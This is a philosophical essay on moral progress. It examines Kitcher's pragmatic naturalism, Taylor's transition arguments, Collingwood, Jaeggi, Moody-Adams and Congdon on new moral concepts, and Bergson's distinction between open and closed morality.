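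Kitcher says that repressive rule treats only the symptoms of altruism failure and is not part of the ethical project. This claim depends on the second version of the function. But it is the first version that explains how ethics could have begun among people who had no morality, since anyone can want fewer fights. The second version requires people to want to take account of everyone's wishes for its own sake, and Buchanan suspects that this is already a moral commitment.

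On Kitcher's account, the two versions had the same results in the early bands. Everyone could threaten to stop cooperating, so keeping the peace required taking account of everyone. Buchanan doubts that these bands were so equal, because many of the present-day societies that are supposed to resemble them have considerable inequality between men and women. Even if the bands were equal, that equality later disappeared, and Buchanan asks why people would have kept remedying altruism failures once the powerful could protect themselves from the consequences. The modern idea of human rights is particularly hard to explain, because it gives rights even to people who can neither threaten nor benefit anyone.

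Buchanan suggests two ways to fill the gap. People may have become able to reason about their norms and come to see that others matter regardless of their power. Or societies that took account of everyone's wishes may have done better than others, so their norms spread. Neither suggestion shows that the original function of ethics is also its present one. Kitcher could instead rely on his claim that ethics acquires new functions. People probably first wore clothes to keep warm, but a wedding dress can serve its purpose without keeping the bride warm. In the same way, taking account of everyone might have begun as a means to peace and become an aim in its own right.

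This reply is plausible, but it means that Kitcher can't establish as much from the history as he wanted. We can know what ethics was originally for without knowing which of its later functions should take priority. Buchanan also notes that a code can take account of everyone's wishes and still give some people's wishes very little weight. Someone who thinks that women's wish to vote should outweigh men's wish to keep politics to themselves needs a moral argument for it. She can give one without mentioning a final end, but she can't derive it from the function of ethics.

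The later method deals better with another of Buchanan's worries. Suppose people treat each other more altruistically because they falsely believe that an invisible being is watching them. If progress is only functional refinement, giving up this belief would not be progress and might even be a step backwards. The later method requires an ideal conversation to be consistent with the best information, so a code's dependence on a falsehood would at least count against it.

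### Whether moral facts explain success

Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, agrees with most of Kitcher's account but thinks it needs moral facts to explain why moral problem-solving succeeds. As with a bridge, whether a moral code works depends on something about the world, not on whether people believe it will work.

Kitcher's evidence against moral facts comes from cases such as John Woolman's. Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who came to oppose slavery, felt uneasy about slavery, reflected on it in religious terms and talked to other Quakers. Kitcher finds no sign that Woolman ever perceived a new moral truth. Rottschaefer replies that Woolman's unease was a response to something real. In Rottschaefer's view, Woolman already knew that violence against free people was wrong, and his empathy led him to notice the same kind of harm where people in his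 community did not usually look for it.

Rottschaefer supports this with research on how children acquire a conscience. Suppose a girl hits her baby brother for no good reason. Her mother can punish her, show anger and withdraw affection, or point out that she has hurt him. Psychologists have found that pointing out the harm works best, although occasional punishment by a caring parent also helps. Rottschaefer concludes that the harm itself helps to explain why children come to believe that hitting is wrong. If their beliefs came only from social pressure, it would be hard to see why pointing out the harm works better than punishment or anger.

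This is a good reason to think that moral beliefs can respond to facts about harm. But Kitcher can agree without accepting any further kind of moral fact. He holds that people's needs for food, shelter and safety are objective, and that moral codes succeed or fail in meeting them. The disagreement is over whether the wrongness of hitting a baby consists wholly or partly in the harm, or depends on what people would agree to in conversation. The research on children doesn't settle this. A slaveholder might see that whipping hurts and still think it justified, and Rottschaefer himself says that emotions give only fallible evidence, which needs to be combined with some moral theory.

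Rottschaefer's view, if right, makes little difference to whether progress needs an end. His moral facts, which he calls moral affordances, are features of particular situations that give people an opportunity to do some good. For example, a child's being hurt gives people an opportunity to help. Such opportunities can exist even if there is no state of the world in which people have taken all of them. Rottschaefer also agrees with Kitcher that progress is an increase in moral value rather than in the number of moral truths people know. Michael Huemer's realism is more ambitious, since he uses moral truths to explain why values in many societies have changed in the same direction.

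### Whether the ideal end comes back

Kitcher can appeal to an ideal conversation and still do without a perfect case, as he claimed to, because the conversation is a procedure for comparing situations. Nobody has ever taken part in one, and nobody ever will, but using it doesn't require describing a perfect society, such as Spencer's fully evolved one. In the same way, we can ask whether a fair and well-informed jury would have convicted a defendant without asking what a world without crime would be like.

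The method does have moral standards built into it, though. Participants have to be sympathetic to one another, and someone has to decide who the stakeholders are. If slaveholders had drawn up the list for a conversation about slavery, they might have included only themselves. As Buchanan points out, people have to settle whose desires count before they can settle how to satisfy conflicting desires. Kitcher can let people challenge the list in a further conversation, but then someone has to decide who takes part in that one. So the method can't be the source of all moral standards, because those who use it must already think that some people matter.

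Kitcher's definition of progress raises a more serious difficulty. According to his ninth principle, a change in moral practice is progressive only if it would survive an "indefinitely proceeding sequence" of justified solutions. Whether abolition was progress would then depend on what people would decide after every problem that might ever come up. Nobody can complete such a sequence, so the definition seems to put progress as far out of reach as Green's absolute end did.

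The sequence does not have to lead to a final state, however. Kitcher's definition requires some parts of morality to be permanent, but his code could keep the rule against slavery and still change for ever in other ways.

Even that seems to be more than progress requires. Suppose that a country reserves half the seats in its parliament for women because parties refuse to nominate them, and repeals the rule fifty years later because nobody needs it. The rule didn't last, but introducing it may still have been progress. Kitcher could say that what lasts is a more general rule, such as "reserve seats for people whom parties refuse to nominate". But it would be simpler to use his eighth principle, which requires only that the participants in an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the earlier situation to the later one. The ninth principle could then remind us that people might later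 discover they were wrong. On this reading, we have good evidence that abolition was progress, though someone might still find a reason to doubt it.

### When the standards change too

Solving a problem can change the standards by which people judge solutions, as Dewey expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a novice and a connoisseur, who may like the same thing. The connoisseur, who has improved her taste by using it, can say what she likes about the thing and has enough experience to be fairly sure that nothing she might find out would put her off. Kitcher thinks ethics acquires new functions as people deal with the old ones, and Rahel Jaeggi's related account also treats progress as learning from problems.

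But if standards change, we need to know whether they have changed for the better. Judging the new standard by the old one would seem to favour the old, and judging it by itself would be circular. A third standard could decide between them, but we would then need a reason to trust it, and so on without end.

This regress is a problem only if people must justify a standard before they can use it. Dewey thought they should hold value judgements provisionally and revise them when problems arise. On this view, they need to examine a standard only when given a reason to doubt it, and they can do so using other standards that nobody is currently questioning. They can make each revision without completing the series, which may never end.

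An old standard can also help people find a better one, which they can then use to correct the old one. The first people to use thermometers could check them against what felt hot and cold. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading, and people can explain why the water feels different to each hand. So they have reason to trust the thermometer over their hands, even though they first trusted it because its readings mostly matched what they felt.

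However, people's approval of each change by the standards they have at the time is not enough for progress. Suppose a society scores 8 for freedom and 2 for public order, and its people weigh the two equally. Each time the society becomes more orderly, they care more about order.

| Move (freedom, order) | How people count order at the time | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (8, 2) to (6, 5) | The same as freedom | 10 | 11 |
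| From (6, 5) to (3, 7) | Double | 16 | 17 |
| From (3, 7) to (0, 9) | Triple | 24 | 27 |

People approve of every move when they make it. But by the standard they started with, their society has become worse, going from 10 to 9, while by the standard they finished with, it has improved enormously, from 14 to 27. We can't tell which verdict is right just from the fact that they solved each problem to their own satisfaction.

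We need to know why they began to care more about order. Perhaps they learned that disorder had been doing more harm than they realised, especially to people too poor to protect themselves. In that case, they corrected a mistake. But if they just got used to being told what to do, or became afraid to say that they missed their freedom, their standard changed without improving.

The campaign for women's rights also changed people's standards. Suppose that people once judged women's position by whether women complained about it, and later also asked what women would want if they knew about other ways of living. The reason for the change was that women brought up to expect very little may not complain even when they are badly off. Someone who used the old standard could accept this reason if she had treated complaints as a sign of what women wanted. If she thought instead that women had a duty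 to be silent, persuading her would take a different argument.

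## Judging the passage from one moral outlook to another

When two people judge by different moral standards, neither can win the argument just by applying her own. But one of them may be able to show that moving from the other's outlook to hers corrects a mistake, while moving the opposite way doesn't. This kind of argument, called a transition argument, ranks two outlooks by the move between them, so it requires neither a completed morality nor a standard that both sides stated at the start.

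The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not A. E. Taylor, who wrote about the perfected life) worked out several versions of this argument. He says in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that whenever he discusses moral disputes with students, someone soon asks for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. Deep disputes seem to have none, because one side rejects any consideration that would settle the matter, and many people conclude that reason can't help.

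Taylor thinks they give up too soon, because people rarely reject each other's basic principles outright. The Nazis claimed that their victims were not fully human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to everyone else, rather than that murder is harmless. Anyone could show that these claims were false without first proving that killing is wrong. Arguing this way means starting from what an opponent already accepts and showing that he can't honestly combine it with what he is defending. Reformers may worry that starting from what people already believe leaves their prejudices in place. Taylor replies that people accept much that they have never put into words, and that putting it into words can change their minds about the rest.

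### Galileo and the Aristotelians

Taylor's main model is the rise of modern physics. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it. A thrown stone puzzled them because it keeps going after it leaves the hand. Philosophers at Padua looked in vain for whatever was pushing it. According to Galileo and his successors, a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, so nothing needs to push the stone.

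People who accept the newer theory can also explain why the Aristotelians kept failing: they were looking for something that did not exist. An Aristotelian can't give a similar explanation of Galileo. Taylor takes this point from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a better theory must explain its predecessor's failures as well as the facts. We usually assess each theory separately. Under MacIntyre's requirement, we also consider how well each explains the other.

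In this case the Aristotelians knew that they had a problem, but the scientific revolution also changed what people wanted from science. Earlier scientists tried to find each thing's place in a meaningful order, so that human beings could live in harmony with it, while later ones tried to find out how things work, which often makes it possible to control them. Taylor says that if the gods on Olympus had compared the two kinds of science before either had produced any results, they would not have ranked one above the other. Each did well by its own standard, and ecological critics still say that modern technology fails by the older one.

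Taylor answers that everyone, in every period, has some practical understanding of how to get things done. Adherents of the older science recognised this knowledge but expected it to remain a set of scattered tricks. They couldn't explain why the tricks grew into an exact and general science with enormous practical success. Modern science has no similar difficulty in explaining its predecessor, so the move was a gain in knowledge. It could still have involved a loss. Someone who learns to dam a river may stop asking how to live beside it, even though the dam's success doesn't show that the question was foolish.

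Taylor thinks some moral changes have the same structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, people took their children to watch an executioner torture a parricide to death. They already thought pain was bad. But they also believed that human society mirrored a cosmic order, and that a punishment had to undo the crime and restore the balance, so a horrible crime needed a horrible punishment. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost their reason for inflicting so much pain but kept their reason against it. To go back, they would need evidence for the cosmic order.

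This is a good argument against anyone who defends torture in that way, though it doesn't work against someone who defends it as a deterrent. Taylor accepts this kind of limit. A transition argument is meant to show people who hold a particular view that another view is better than theirs, whatever else turns out to be true. A third view may later replace both. He quotes MacIntyre, who says the most anyone can claim is to have "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

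### Removing a confusion

In both examples, the better view explains something that the worse one can't. Taylor thinks people can sometimes tell that a change is a gain from how it came about alone, without comparing how well the two views perform. For example, someone who sees a pink elephant in a classroom rubs her eyes and looks again. If the elephant is still there, she trusts the second look more than the first, even though an elephant is extremely unlikely, because she knows that looking carefully reduces mistakes.

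His example of a moral change is a boy called Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete eventually realises that he has been assuming the eldest child deserves more than the others. He has never stated this principle to himself, and when he does, he rejects it. His behaviour improves, and he is confident that he has grown up rather than merely changed, because his old attitude depended on a belief he couldn't hold once he recognised it.

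But suppose Pete had stated the principle and agreed with it. He would then have demanded his privileges with a clear conscience. Plenty of societies have given the eldest son the whole estate, and their members understood what they were doing. Once a person becomes clear about an assumption, he must choose whether to keep it, and his other values determine his choice. Pete's change was moral growth partly because he already had a clearer belief that family members should treat one another fairly.

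Taylor thinks something similar has happened on a much larger scale. People in very different cultures seem to feel that human beings are especially important and call for special treatment. Once people can imagine extending this respect to everyone, those who want to exclude women have to say something like "women are human too, but unfortunately they are weaker", and others can check whether the excuse is true. But Taylor admits that we hardly understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and he expects that reason won't settle some disputes.

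### Ten fish instead of five

A new way of life might correct the mistakes of an old one and still lose something the old one had. The British philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood, in *The Idea of History*, imagines a community that lives on fish. If the fish ran out and people dug for roots instead, nobody would call it progress. But if they found a better method of fishing, so that an average fisherman caught ten fish a day instead of five, most people would call that progress.

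An older fisherman may disagree. He needs only five fish, he has no use for half a day's leisure, and the customs and religion he values grew up around the old method. He thinks the community is in decline. The younger generation prefers the new method, but according to Collingwood this hardly counts as a judgement, because young people usually reject their parents' way of life without understanding it. A historian can't judge the change just by counting the fish, either. He also has to find out what people did with the extra fish or time, and what they gave up to get them.

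Collingwood concludes that only someone who understands both ways of life from the inside can compare them, so a revolutionary who wants to call his revolution progress must also be a historian. He warns that historians tend to call a period dark when they have too little evidence about it or can't enter into its way of thinking. He also says that progress replaces something good with something better, rather than something bad with something good. This is an odd claim to apply to slavery, since an abolitionist doesn't have to find anything good in it. But she does need to know how slave societies grew food, raised children and cared for the sick if the society she wants is to do these things too.

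On Collingwood's definition, a change is progress if the later way of life solves problems the earlier one could not solve and keeps the earlier one's solutions. There must be "gain without any corresponding loss", because he thinks nobody can weigh a loss against a gain. The same cautious rule produces partial orderings, and it leaves many changes unranked. Collingwood thought it pointless to ask whether a whole period was better than the one before, or whether a peasant was happier than a millionaire.

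Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, describes a similar worry that, in political talk of progress, people list good things and forget that they may have to give up some to get others. Collingwood's rule prevents that mistake, but it is too strict. A fishing community that ends its famines and forgets one of its songs has made progress, and we can say so without a unit for measuring both famines and songs.

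Abolition also fails the test as stated. Slavery solved the planters' problem of getting their cotton picked cheaply, and abolition took that solution away. We could reply that a society has no duty to preserve that solution, because planters were never entitled to it. This reply is right, but it relies on a moral judgement about which solutions matter, and comparing old and new solutions doesn't supply that judgement.

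### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, in her book *Progress and Regression*, hopes to judge changes by how they happen rather than by where they lead. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, quotes her description of progress as "a mode, a way in which change occurs". In her view, a society progresses when it learns from its difficulties by seeing them as part of a wider situation and correcting its self-deceptions. For example, people who accepted same-sex marriage came to think that marriage has purposes besides having children, and gave up rigid ideas about the roles of husbands and wives.

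A society regresses when it blocks its own learning by shielding itself from experiences that would force it to think again. According to Fuerstein, Jaeggi sees this in right-wing movements that insist the traditional family is natural while actual families change.

She doesn't want to place every society on a single path of development with Europe ahead, because different societies have different problems and may solve them in different ways. But she also thinks criticism would have little force if each society could be judged only by its own standards. Her criteria are meant to apply everywhere, since we can ask whether any society is learning or preventing itself from learning. She expects them to count the end of American slavery, the defeat of Nazism and the end of legal violence within marriage as progress.

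Fuerstein objects that we don't normally say someone has learned something unless we think she is now closer to the truth. Supporters of Donald Trump, or of the German party AfD, may say that mass immigration was an experiment that failed and that they have learned from it. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong because he rejects their factual and moral beliefs, and he can't fault their learning without relying on that rejection. Getting the facts right wouldn't be enough either, since a person can accept that nature prescribes no roles for men and women and still prefer a society with traditional ones.

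He concludes that Jaeggi's process gives firm verdicts only to people who already accept liberal values such as equality and freedom. If a society that ignores women's frustrations is failing to learn, this is as true in Pakistan as in Germany. We would then have to rank Sweden above Pakistan on the treatment of women, which is the kind of comparison Jaeggi wanted to avoid. Fuerstein calls this "weak hegemony", meaning that the West ranks higher on many issues but that this does not imply a right to impose its ways on anyone. Wilkinson also criticizes the moral side of Jaeggi's and Kitcher's accounts, which he calls "deficient, indeterminate, uncritical".

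Fuerstein is right that we can't judge a change in moral outlook by the idea of learning alone. But we don't have to be liberals to recognise some cases of blocked learning. A government that jails anyone who reports a famine will find it harder to learn that people are starving, and this is a defect even if the government only wants a large army. The government could also, like Dewey's planter, learn all the facts and still not care. To criticise it for that, we need some value like equal concern, which isn't exclusive to liberals, since several religions taught it long before liberalism existed.

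Discomfort at ranking Sweden above Pakistan is also no reason to think the ranking is false. The ranking concerns only one part of life and doesn't imply that Swedes are better people or that their society is better overall. Fuerstein says the values he has in mind need not fully describe an ideal society.

### Whether the right method is enough

Perhaps a change counts as progress because people reached it by a good method. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this idea using Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedure. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because it is meant to convict only the guilty but sometimes fails. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the procedure is practically perfect, because the first child has every reason to cut it equally. In both cases, the right result doesn't depend on the procedure. But when people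 gamble freely and honestly, no division of the money is right apart from the betting, and whatever division they end up with is fair because of how they reached it.

If moral progress were like this, people could make it without knowing anything about ultimate moral goals. They could discover the right method by studying clear cases, such as abolition, and working out what the reformers did well. The paper tests this idea on Kitcher's conversation among everyone affected and finds two difficulties.

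Suppose that everyone in a society, including the women, accepts that women should not have careers. Nobody complains, so nobody discusses it. Kitcher's periodic checks are meant for such cases, but if nothing apart from the procedure could make the restriction wrong, it is hard to see what people would be checking for. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* suggests that defenders of this view should accept this and give up the belief that people ought to make progress where nobody sees a problem. That seems too much to give up, because nobody would then have a reason to change the most thorough oppression, the kind that leaves its victims unable to imagine anything else.

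The other difficulty is explaining why moral progress matters. The method may help people live together and carry out their own plans, but being useful in this way would not show that it makes anyone's conduct morally better. As a possible answer, the paper suggests that people may create moral facts by taking part in shared practices, as they do facts about money and marriage. It leaves open whether this answer will work.

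Rawls's example of the bets also shows that a procedure can make a result acceptable without making it better than what came before. If I win £50 from a friend on Monday and she wins it back on Tuesday, both results are fair, but neither is an improvement on the other. Suppose that one well-conducted conversation leads a society from outlook A to outlook B, and another leads it back to A, though nothing else has changed. If the method alone made a change progress, both moves would be progress, so each outlook would be better than the other. Kitcher's requirement that progressive changes last would exclude the move to B, but the example of reserved seats in parliament showed that this requirement is too strict.

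### Converts in both directions

People move between moral outlooks in both directions. Suppose Ruth grows up in a strict religious community where fathers and elders make all the important decisions. She leaves at thirty and says she used to confuse goodness with obedience. Martin grows up outside the community, joins it at thirty, and says he used to confuse freedom with doing whatever he felt like.

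Ruth and Martin each describe their own change as the removal of an error, and each can explain why the other went wrong. Ruth thinks Martin was lonely and wanted someone to tell him what to do. Martin thinks Ruth was tempted by an easier life. Taylor says that people often see an error clearly only once they have left it behind. That may be true, but both converts will say it about their own change.

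We can't settle this by asking who feels more certain. Saying that someone has cleared up a confusion or learned something implies that she got it right. So we should ask Ruth and Martin exactly what error each of them corrected, and check whether it really was an error without assuming that the new outlook is correct. Perhaps the elders told Ruth that people who leave end up destitute, and she found that most don't. Martin may have believed that everyone in the community was miserable, and found that many were happy.

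If so, both of them corrected a real mistake, and the two corrections are compatible. A third person could accept both that goodness is not the same as obedience and that freedom is not the same as doing whatever one feels like, and have a better outlook than Ruth or Martin started with. A conversion usually changes many beliefs at once, and some of the changes may be gains while others are losses. Judging these changes separately removes part of the tie.

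We can also test their explanations of each other. If Martin had a happy marriage and plenty of friends when he joined, loneliness is a poor explanation of why he joined. If Ruth's life has been much harder since she left, and she still doesn't want to go back, Martin's explanation is doubtful. The community may also fail by its own standards. Suppose its members say that the elders should choose people's husbands and wives because this makes marriages happy, and most of the marriages turn out to be unhappy. The members then have the kind of problem the Aristotelians had with the stone, and Ruth can explain it more easily than Martin can.

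Counting converts is less useful than it looks. Suppose the community has 1,000 members, a million people live outside it, and 20 people leave and 20 join every year. Then 2 per cent of members leave each year, but only 0.002 per cent of outsiders join. These rates seem to favour Ruth, but they may not reflect what people would choose, since most outsiders may never have heard of the community and many members may want to leave but have nowhere to go. Taylor also points out that people's wanting something, as addicted smokers want cigarettes, doesn't show that they ought to want it.

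Collingwood's requirement doesn't decide between Ruth and Martin, because both have lived in both ways. They may agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether a woman should have a say in whom she marries. Ruth can ask Martin whether he would accept the arrangement if he were one of the daughters. If he believes that everyone counts equally before God, this is another transition argument, because it shows him that two of his own beliefs conflict, though it may not settle which one he should give up. If he thinks that daughters matter less, Ruth has to defend the claim that they matter equally, and she can't do that by appealing to the history of either conversion.

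### Coercion and indoctrination

Suppose Martin did not join freely. The elders locked him up and kept him awake until he announced that he had seen the light. His feeling of having escaped from an error now counts for very little, and we don't need a moral premise to say so. The same treatment could have made him announce almost anything, so his announcement is no evidence that what he says is true.

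*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that a bad origin doesn't prove a moral outlook wrong. People may know that they acquired a belief under coercion and still maintain that they would have come to it in complete freedom. What matters is whether the belief survives when they examine it under better conditions. Taylor notes that doctrines calling for greater respect for individuals sometimes spread by conquest, as Islam did in the Middle East and liberalism did in the colonies. But Islam spread without conquest in Indonesia, as Buddhism did in India. Someone whose ancestors were forced to convert can therefore also ask what attracted people who had a choice.

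The test that discredits Martin's forced conversion would discredit too many beliefs if we applied it to all of them. Parents praise and punish their children, and most children would have learned different values from different parents. If that were enough to discredit a belief, none of us could trust our belief that cruelty is wrong. It makes more sense to ask whether people can later correct what they were taught. Adults who can hear objections, meet people who live differently and change their minds without punishment have some chance of noticing what their parents got wrong. Even someone who cares only about avoiding error therefore has a reason to value these conditions.

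"Without punishment" is harder to apply than it sounds, though. When Ruth leaves, her family stops speaking to her. They may be trying to force her to come back, or they may just be choosing whom to spend time with, as everyone does. We can't tell whether this is coercion from how much it hurts, because a man who ends an engagement also causes pain without coercing anyone. It depends partly on what parents owe an adult daughter who disagrees with them. We can exclude beatings, sleep deprivation and lies because they are bad ways of finding anything out, but to exclude a family's silence we need a moral view about families, though we don't need to know what a perfect family would be like.

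## How ideals can go beyond current practice

A transition argument compares two outlooks that people already have. But somebody has to think of the better outlook first, often while everyone around her accepts the worse one, and it is hard to see where she gets it from. If she takes her ideal from the practices she grew up with, it seems unlikely to give her grounds to condemn them. If she takes it from somewhere else, she seems to need a standard outside all practices, and the obvious candidate is a completed morality.

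Dewey's claim that an ideal must be rooted in existing conditions fits cases in which a society plainly breaks its own rules, as a republic does when it guarantees liberty but keeps slaves. The claim is harder to apply when people don't see that anything is wrong, or feel that something is wrong but have no words for it.

### Naming sexual harassment

Until the mid-1970s, English had no common name for the sexual harassment that many women experienced from men at work. The American feminist writer Gloria Steinem later said it was "just called life". From 1969, women in the American women's movement met in small groups to compare their experiences, and found that what each had blamed on bad luck or on herself had happened to others in much the same way.

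In 1975 Carmita Wood applied for unemployment benefit after leaving an office job at Cornell University because of a physicist's sexual advances. The state rejected her claim, saying she had left for personal reasons. Activists who took up her case planned a public meeting and needed a word for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but chose "sexual harassment" because they wanted a term that also covered persistent behaviour short of threats.

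Moody-Adams's account of progress in belief fits this case well. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) describes the process as "semantic deepening", in which people come to understand better what a moral concept means and to whom it applies. Most people in 1975 already believed that an employer should not demand bribes from his staff, and that nobody should touch another person against her will. The new term helped them see that these beliefs applied to behaviour they had thought of as flirting. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams treats the naming of unnamed injustices as one kind of "language activism", and argues that social movements produce moral knowledge that philosophers need. But she allows for new words more readily than for wholly new concepts. In her earlier paper, she argues that a moral insight could not spread unless people could make sense of it through familiar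 concepts, such as justice or compassion.

On this account, an ideal gets its authority from concepts that people already accept. A manager who saw nothing wrong with pressing his secretary for sex had to explain how this differed from pressing her for money, which he already accepted was wrong. This largely explains how ideals can go beyond current practice, because a society's practices include the concepts people use to justify what they do, and those concepts often apply to more cases than anyone has noticed.

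"Deepening" may not cover everything the women did. Someone could understand the unjust use of power well in general and still not know that harassers often control their victims' promotion, that victims keep quiet because they expect nobody to believe them, or that many small acts can add up to a serious wrong. Women learned these things by comparing experiences, and what they learned gave other people a reason to revise older concepts. American judges at first tended to treat such complaints as private matters, and the Supreme Court did not accept until 1986 that harassment could be a form of sex discrimination.

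Moody-Adams can accept this, since anyone can explain the new concept in familiar terms. But it affects how much we should blame people who failed to see the wrong. She attributes many moral failures to people refusing to know what they can and should know. That may be true of the physicist, who could see that his advances were unwelcome, but it is less obviously true of colleagues who noticed only that another secretary had left.

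Criticism can go beyond current practice without a new ideal, because people sometimes have a concept and fail to apply it. In surveys between 1980 and 1994, about 40 per cent of women working for the US federal government reported sexual harassment. Yet many people did not realise how common it was until the #MeToo campaign of 2017, in which 4.7 million Facebook users took part within a day.

A new idea can also come after a change in practice. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges Moody-Adams's suggestion that people first gain a moral insight and then act on it. If the law obliges a firm to promote women, men who then work under a woman may form a new idea of what women can do, and only later come to think the old rule was unjust.

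Deepening a concept can go wrong in two ways. People may extend it to cases that lack what made the first cases wrong, as a manager would if she called every criticism of her work harassment. The concept itself may also be a bad one. Medieval inquisitors came to understand heresy in more detail and found it in more places, but this was not moral progress. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Moody-Adams thinks that people can judge progress only relative to particular concepts, so the world can become freer on some conception of freedom but not simply better. The example of the inquisitors shows that this view is incomplete, because we also need to judge which concepts are worth deepening. We can do this without knowing a final end, since compassion for the people the authorities burned is enough to make us doubt the value of hunting heretics.

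People can come to grasp an ideal more fully without ever being able to grasp it completely. For example, a person can understand justice better than her grandparents did even if new kinds of injustice will always turn up.

### Names that change what they describe

Congdon (2023), in *Moral Articulation*, argues that new moral concepts do more than describe existing wrongs. Before women had a word for harassment, they already felt anger and humiliation in response to something real. Having the word made it possible for them to report harassment or campaign against it, and people began to think differently about related matters such as coercion.

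Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* contains several philosophers' responses to Congdon's book. In one, Kristina Gehrman discusses one of Congdon's examples, the lovers Maurice and Clive in E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*. Once they begin to understand their feelings as love, they can do things they could not have intended before, such as write a love letter or be faithful to each other. Congdon replies that Maurice may work out what it means to write a love letter partly by writing one.

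As Congdon reads Moody-Adams, concepts such as justice and dignity were always available in principle, and people misunderstood them or failed to act on them. He thinks instead that what counts as a good human life can itself change as people find new words for it. This goes further beyond current practice than deepening our understanding of existing concepts does, but it makes mistakes more harmful. If people live by a bad new concept, Congdon says, they "recreate the world in [their] own bad image".

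Gehrman gives the example of same-sex marriage. Some feminists think marriage is an unjust institution, and extending it to gay couples only brings more people under its control. Gehrman points out that nobody can find out whether they are right until the new kind of marriage exists, when it will be too late to undo it. This is a fair warning, but it supports the view that creating something new doesn't settle its value, since otherwise there would be nothing to find out.

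Mark Hopwood, another contributor, argues that Congdon needs something above the concept of the human. If some people, but not all, learned to read minds or stopped ageing, telling everyone to "be human" would not show the two groups how to treat each other. Hopwood concludes that people can judge changes in human life as better or worse only in the light of what the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called the Good, which is transcendent and cannot be defined.

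Congdon answers that an appeal to the Good gives people no guidance about particular situations. Dewey made the same complaint about Green's absolute end. Hopwood's example does show that the two groups would need a standard that did not belong to only one of them. But that standard could be quite ordinary. Members of both groups could be hurt, deceived or imprisoned, which would give each group reasons to treat the other decently.

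### Bergson's history of justice

The French philosopher Henri Bergson made the strongest claims about moral creation. In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), he distinguished two kinds of morality. Closed morality consists of the duties that hold a group together, which people learn through habit and social pressure. Open morality is concerned with everyone, and it spreads because people are drawn to exceptional individuals who live by it, such as saints and mystics.

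Green thought that people had gradually extended their concern from the family to humanity. Bergson denied that anyone could come to love humanity just by loving larger and larger groups. He argued that members of a closed society stand together partly against outsiders, so patriotism includes a readiness to fight, however large the country. He thought that moving to an open morality, which includes all humanity, took a leap, though he also described a soul "in process of opening" that has left the closed state without reaching the open one.

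Bergson used justice as his main example. He thought the idea began with barter, in which people had to exchange things of equal value, which is why justice is still pictured with a pair of scales. People then applied it to injuries and demanded an eye for an eye, though the penalty depended on the victim's rank. Justice of this kind could exist alongside slavery, because it only required giving each person what was due to someone of that rank.

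Modern people also believe that each person has rights that no benefit to others can outweigh. Bergson imagines that the human race can exist only if an innocent man suffers eternal torment. We might accept this, he says, if a potion could make us forget it, but if we had to go on knowing, we would rather the planet blew up. People would not come to believe in such rights by weighing one thing against another, however carefully. Bergson traced this belief to the prophets of Israel and to Christianity. The Stoics had already said that all men were brothers, but he thought they regarded this as a fine idea that nobody could put into practice, and they made no attempt to free the slaves.

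Bergson thought that earlier forms of justice look like steps towards human rights only in hindsight. A historian can define justice as equal rights for everyone, then find a little of it in barter, more in the law of retaliation and more still in the Stoics. People can always define the latest stage by a concept and arrange the earlier stages according to how much of that concept they contain. But if the direction had existed in advance, people could have predicted the next stage, and nobody would have had to create it. Similarly, he wrote elsewhere that readers can now find something Romantic in certain classical writers only because the Romantics came later and taught them what to look for.

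We can imagine two ancient cities. The first trades honestly with foreigners but has separate laws for nobles and commoners. The second has one law for all its citizens but cheats foreigners. Nothing in either city determines which was the forerunner of later morality. The second will look like the forerunner if the later morality is mainly about equality before the law, and the first will if it is mainly about fairness to strangers.

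Bergson's argument is a good argument against explaining moral history as the pursuit of an end that was there from the start, but it doesn't show that we are wrong to rank the earlier stages. Sailors had scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C, and a doctor today can say that their diet lacked it without supposing that ships' cooks were trying to provide it. Similarly, we can say that the first city wronged its commoners, even if nobody there had an idea of equal rights. Thomas Nagel's view that some moral reasons become accessible only at a certain point in history would also allow this judgment.

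### Whether success makes a morality better

According to Bergson, people accept a new morality because it attracts them, and its authority comes from an emotion that precedes any argument for it. Lefebvre (2016), in *Bergson et les droits de l'homme*, applies this to human rights. He reads Bergson as saying that the true potential of human rights is to introduce everyone to a way of life open to love and joy, and that this matters more than protecting people from abuse.

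Bergson compares moral reform to art. A work of genius may baffle its first audience and then gradually form the taste by which later audiences admire it. Great reforms likewise look impossible at first, because they would work only in a society whose members already had the attitudes the reforms would produce. Someone has to break this circle by living the new way before society is ready for it.

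But if a new morality creates the taste by which people judge it, every morality that wins will seem to be progress. Suppose that Nazi Germany had won the war and brought up three generations of children in its beliefs. They would have admired the founders of Nazism, and their history books would have presented Germany's past as a series of steps towards it. They would have judged their morality by a standard it had created, just as Bergson thinks the heirs of Christianity judge theirs.

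Bergson answers that the great moral creations each opened a group that had been closed, and that they had this in common regardless of how people later described them. Nazism did the opposite, so it would not have been progress however many people it won over.

This answer works only if openness is better than closure for some reason that doesn't depend on which side won. Bergson can't just say that we value openness, because if the Nazis had won, their grandchildren would have said the same about racial purity. He could say that exclusion harms the people it excludes, which a slave in Athens knew from experience before Christianity. But then he has to give up the idea that a new morality creates the whole standard by which people should judge it. He can still hold that nobody could have foreseen the new morality, and that it took an act of creation to make people care about the slave.

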